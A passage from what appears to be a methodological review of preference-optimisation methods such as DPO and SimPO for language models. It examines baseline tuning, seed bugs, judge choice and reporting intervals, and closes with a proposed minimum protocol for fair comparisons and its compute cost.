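|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66 | 53.90, 55.19, 53.98 | 54.36 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.54, 52.16, 52.01 | 52.24 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.33, 53.22, 48.90 | 51.15 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.58, 49.43, 48.22 | 49.08 |
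| SimPO | 43.44 | 36.85, 38.06, 41.09 | 38.67 |

The ranking stayed the same, but the gap between DPO and SimPO grew from 7.7 points to 10.4. For both methods, the original score was higher than all three new scores.

The bug may also affect the comparison of 20 losses. Li reports that 12 of them still produced identical final training losses across all five seeds. Yet each of the 20 has some spread in its GSM8K scores, even though the evaluation always picked the model's most likely next token and so should have given identical models identical scores. Li does not explain this spread, so the standard deviations in that experiment, and therefore ORPO's p-value, are less trustworthy. Other teams can easily catch this kind of bug by checking that the data order and final loss change with the seed.

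### Four method papers from 2026

The four papers in the next table propose new losses and compare them with DPO and other baselines. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* introduces RDPO, which sets a wider target gap between two responses when their ratings are further apart.

| Paper | Data | Tuning of baselines | Repeated runs | Intervals | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
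| Khorasani and colleagues | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, with human labels | Settings from earlier work, not fully retuned | No, one seed | Yes, over prompts | A Skywork reward model, and GPT-4.1 on AlpacaEval |
| Yuan and colleagues (HyPO) | Mainly UltraFeedback | Two learning rates and two betas for each retrained method | None given with the main results | None given with the main results | GPT-4 Turbo |
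| Fan and colleagues (ξ-DPO) | Four public datasets labelled by reward models | A published search range for each method | None given | None given | GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-4 on MT-Bench |
| *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (RDPO) | UltraFeedback, with GPT-4 ratings | Mostly one fixed beta and learning rate | No, one run for each of three starting models | Standard deviations across starting models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

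All four teams took steps to make the comparison fairer, but none dealt with every problem. Yuan and colleagues gave DPO the same small search as their own method. However, they picked each winner by validation loss, which was a poor guide to chat performance in the Qwen3 experiments, and they used released checkpoints for some baselines. The RDPO team tried five values of their method's extra constant on one model but left DPO at a beta of 0.1. They also tuned two baselines. They kept the chosen constant for the other two models, which makes those results a cleaner test. RDPO came first in three of the six combinations of model and benchmark.

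ξ-DPO reduces tuning by relying on a rule to choose between its two settings, based on the strength of the reward model used to build the dataset. On one Llama 3 dataset, the recommended setting gave a length-controlled win rate of 57.5 and the other gave 19.2. A user with a new dataset has to classify it correctly, although one trial run would probably reveal a mistake this large.

A baseline can perform so badly that beating it is no evidence that a new method is good. In the 8-billion-parameter experiment by Khorasani and colleagues, β-DPO won only 9% of comparisons with DPO, and its answers were more than twice as long. Liao and colleagues, by contrast, found that β-DPO beat DPO on three of four models. Khorasani and colleagues' β-DPO run probably went wrong, so it is fairer to judge the new method by its lead over SimPO.

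Headline results also tend to combine several changes. These are the length-controlled win rates for HyPO on Llama 3 8B:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3 |
| HyPO's change to the loss alone | 28.8 |
| SimPO | 30.7 |
| HyPO with an added margin and a reference model already trained with SimPO | 34.7 |

The change to the loss accounts for 4.5 of the 10.4 points gained over DPO. With only that change, the method scored below SimPO, although its uncorrected win rate was higher (28.5 to 26.2). The full version also needs a SimPO training run to produce the reference model. The paper helpfully includes the ablations that show this. Its summary figure, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, is less informative because a small baseline inflates percentages. For example, one Mistral model's Arena-Hard score rose from 7.9 to 13.9, which is a gain of 6 points but a relative increase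 of 76%.

Khorasani and colleagues ran a similar check by fixing the learned scale at a constant. On the 800 prompts, that version won 56.6% of comparisons with DPO, while the full method won 65.3%. Both this method and RDPO take into account how strongly a rater preferred one response, which DPO ignores. Their gains could come more from this extra information than from the particular formula, but both papers help separate the two effects by including other methods that use such information.

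Only one of the four papers gives intervals around its main results, and they cover the choice of prompts, not variation in training. RDPO reports standard deviations across three starting models, which show how well the gain carries over to other models but don't replace repeated runs.

The RDPO comparison used a judge from a different company than the model that rated its training data, which is an advantage. Khorasani and colleagues also benefited from using a second judge, because their two evaluations ranked SimPO and DPO differently. On HelpSteer3 prompts, the Skywork reward model scored SimPO's answers above DPO's 58.9% of the time. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as judge, SimPO's length-controlled win rate was slightly lower than DPO's, at 15.3% against 16.4%. Their new method came first in both evaluations, with 21.6% on AlpacaEval, so its lead does not depend on a single judge.

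### Whether full tuning costs too much

Researchers who propose new methods can reasonably reply that nobody can tune every baseline fully. The search by Ahrabian and colleagues took about 86,000 GPU-hours for three methods on one model, equivalent to two weeks on their full 256-GPU cluster. Li also defends using published defaults by arguing that many practitioners use them. That is a fair reason to test defaults, provided that the settings match the published ones and the conclusion is about the defaults, not the methods at their best.

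Cost is less of an obstacle for small models. The 100 runs in Li's comparison of 20 losses took about 30 GPU-hours. Trying nine settings for each loss would take 180 runs, or about 100 GPU-hours including evaluation, which would cost about $300 at the $3 an hour that Li assumes. Larger models need a more selective search, and dropping the weakest settings early can save much of the cost.

### A minimum protocol

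A paper that claims one method is better than another should do at least the following:

1. Train both methods from the same checkpoint, on the same pairs and in the same code. If the new method needs extra data, auxiliary models or a special reference model, count their cost and test the method without them.
2. Give each method the same number of trial runs, say six, over ranges that suit its own formula and include its recommended settings. If the winner lies at the edge of a range, extend the range. Publish all the trial results so that readers can see what a smaller search would find.
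3. Choose the settings on development prompts, and keep the test prompts for the final comparison.
4. Retrain each method at its chosen settings with five new seeds, and check that the runs differ.
5. Name the main comparison in advance. Report its difference with an interval that covers both prompts and training runs, and correct any other significance tests for their number.
6. Use a judge from a different model family from the labeller, report answer lengths, and include at least one benchmark that needs no judge.

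Comparing two methods this way takes 22 training runs. At about 6 GPU-hours each, roughly what Li needed for a 7-billion-parameter DPO run, the total is 132 GPU-hours, or $400. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, at 165 GPU-hours a run, the total is about 3,600 GPU-hours, or almost $11,000. A team that cannot afford this can still publish one run of each method, but the result supports a claim only about the two trained models, not about the methods.
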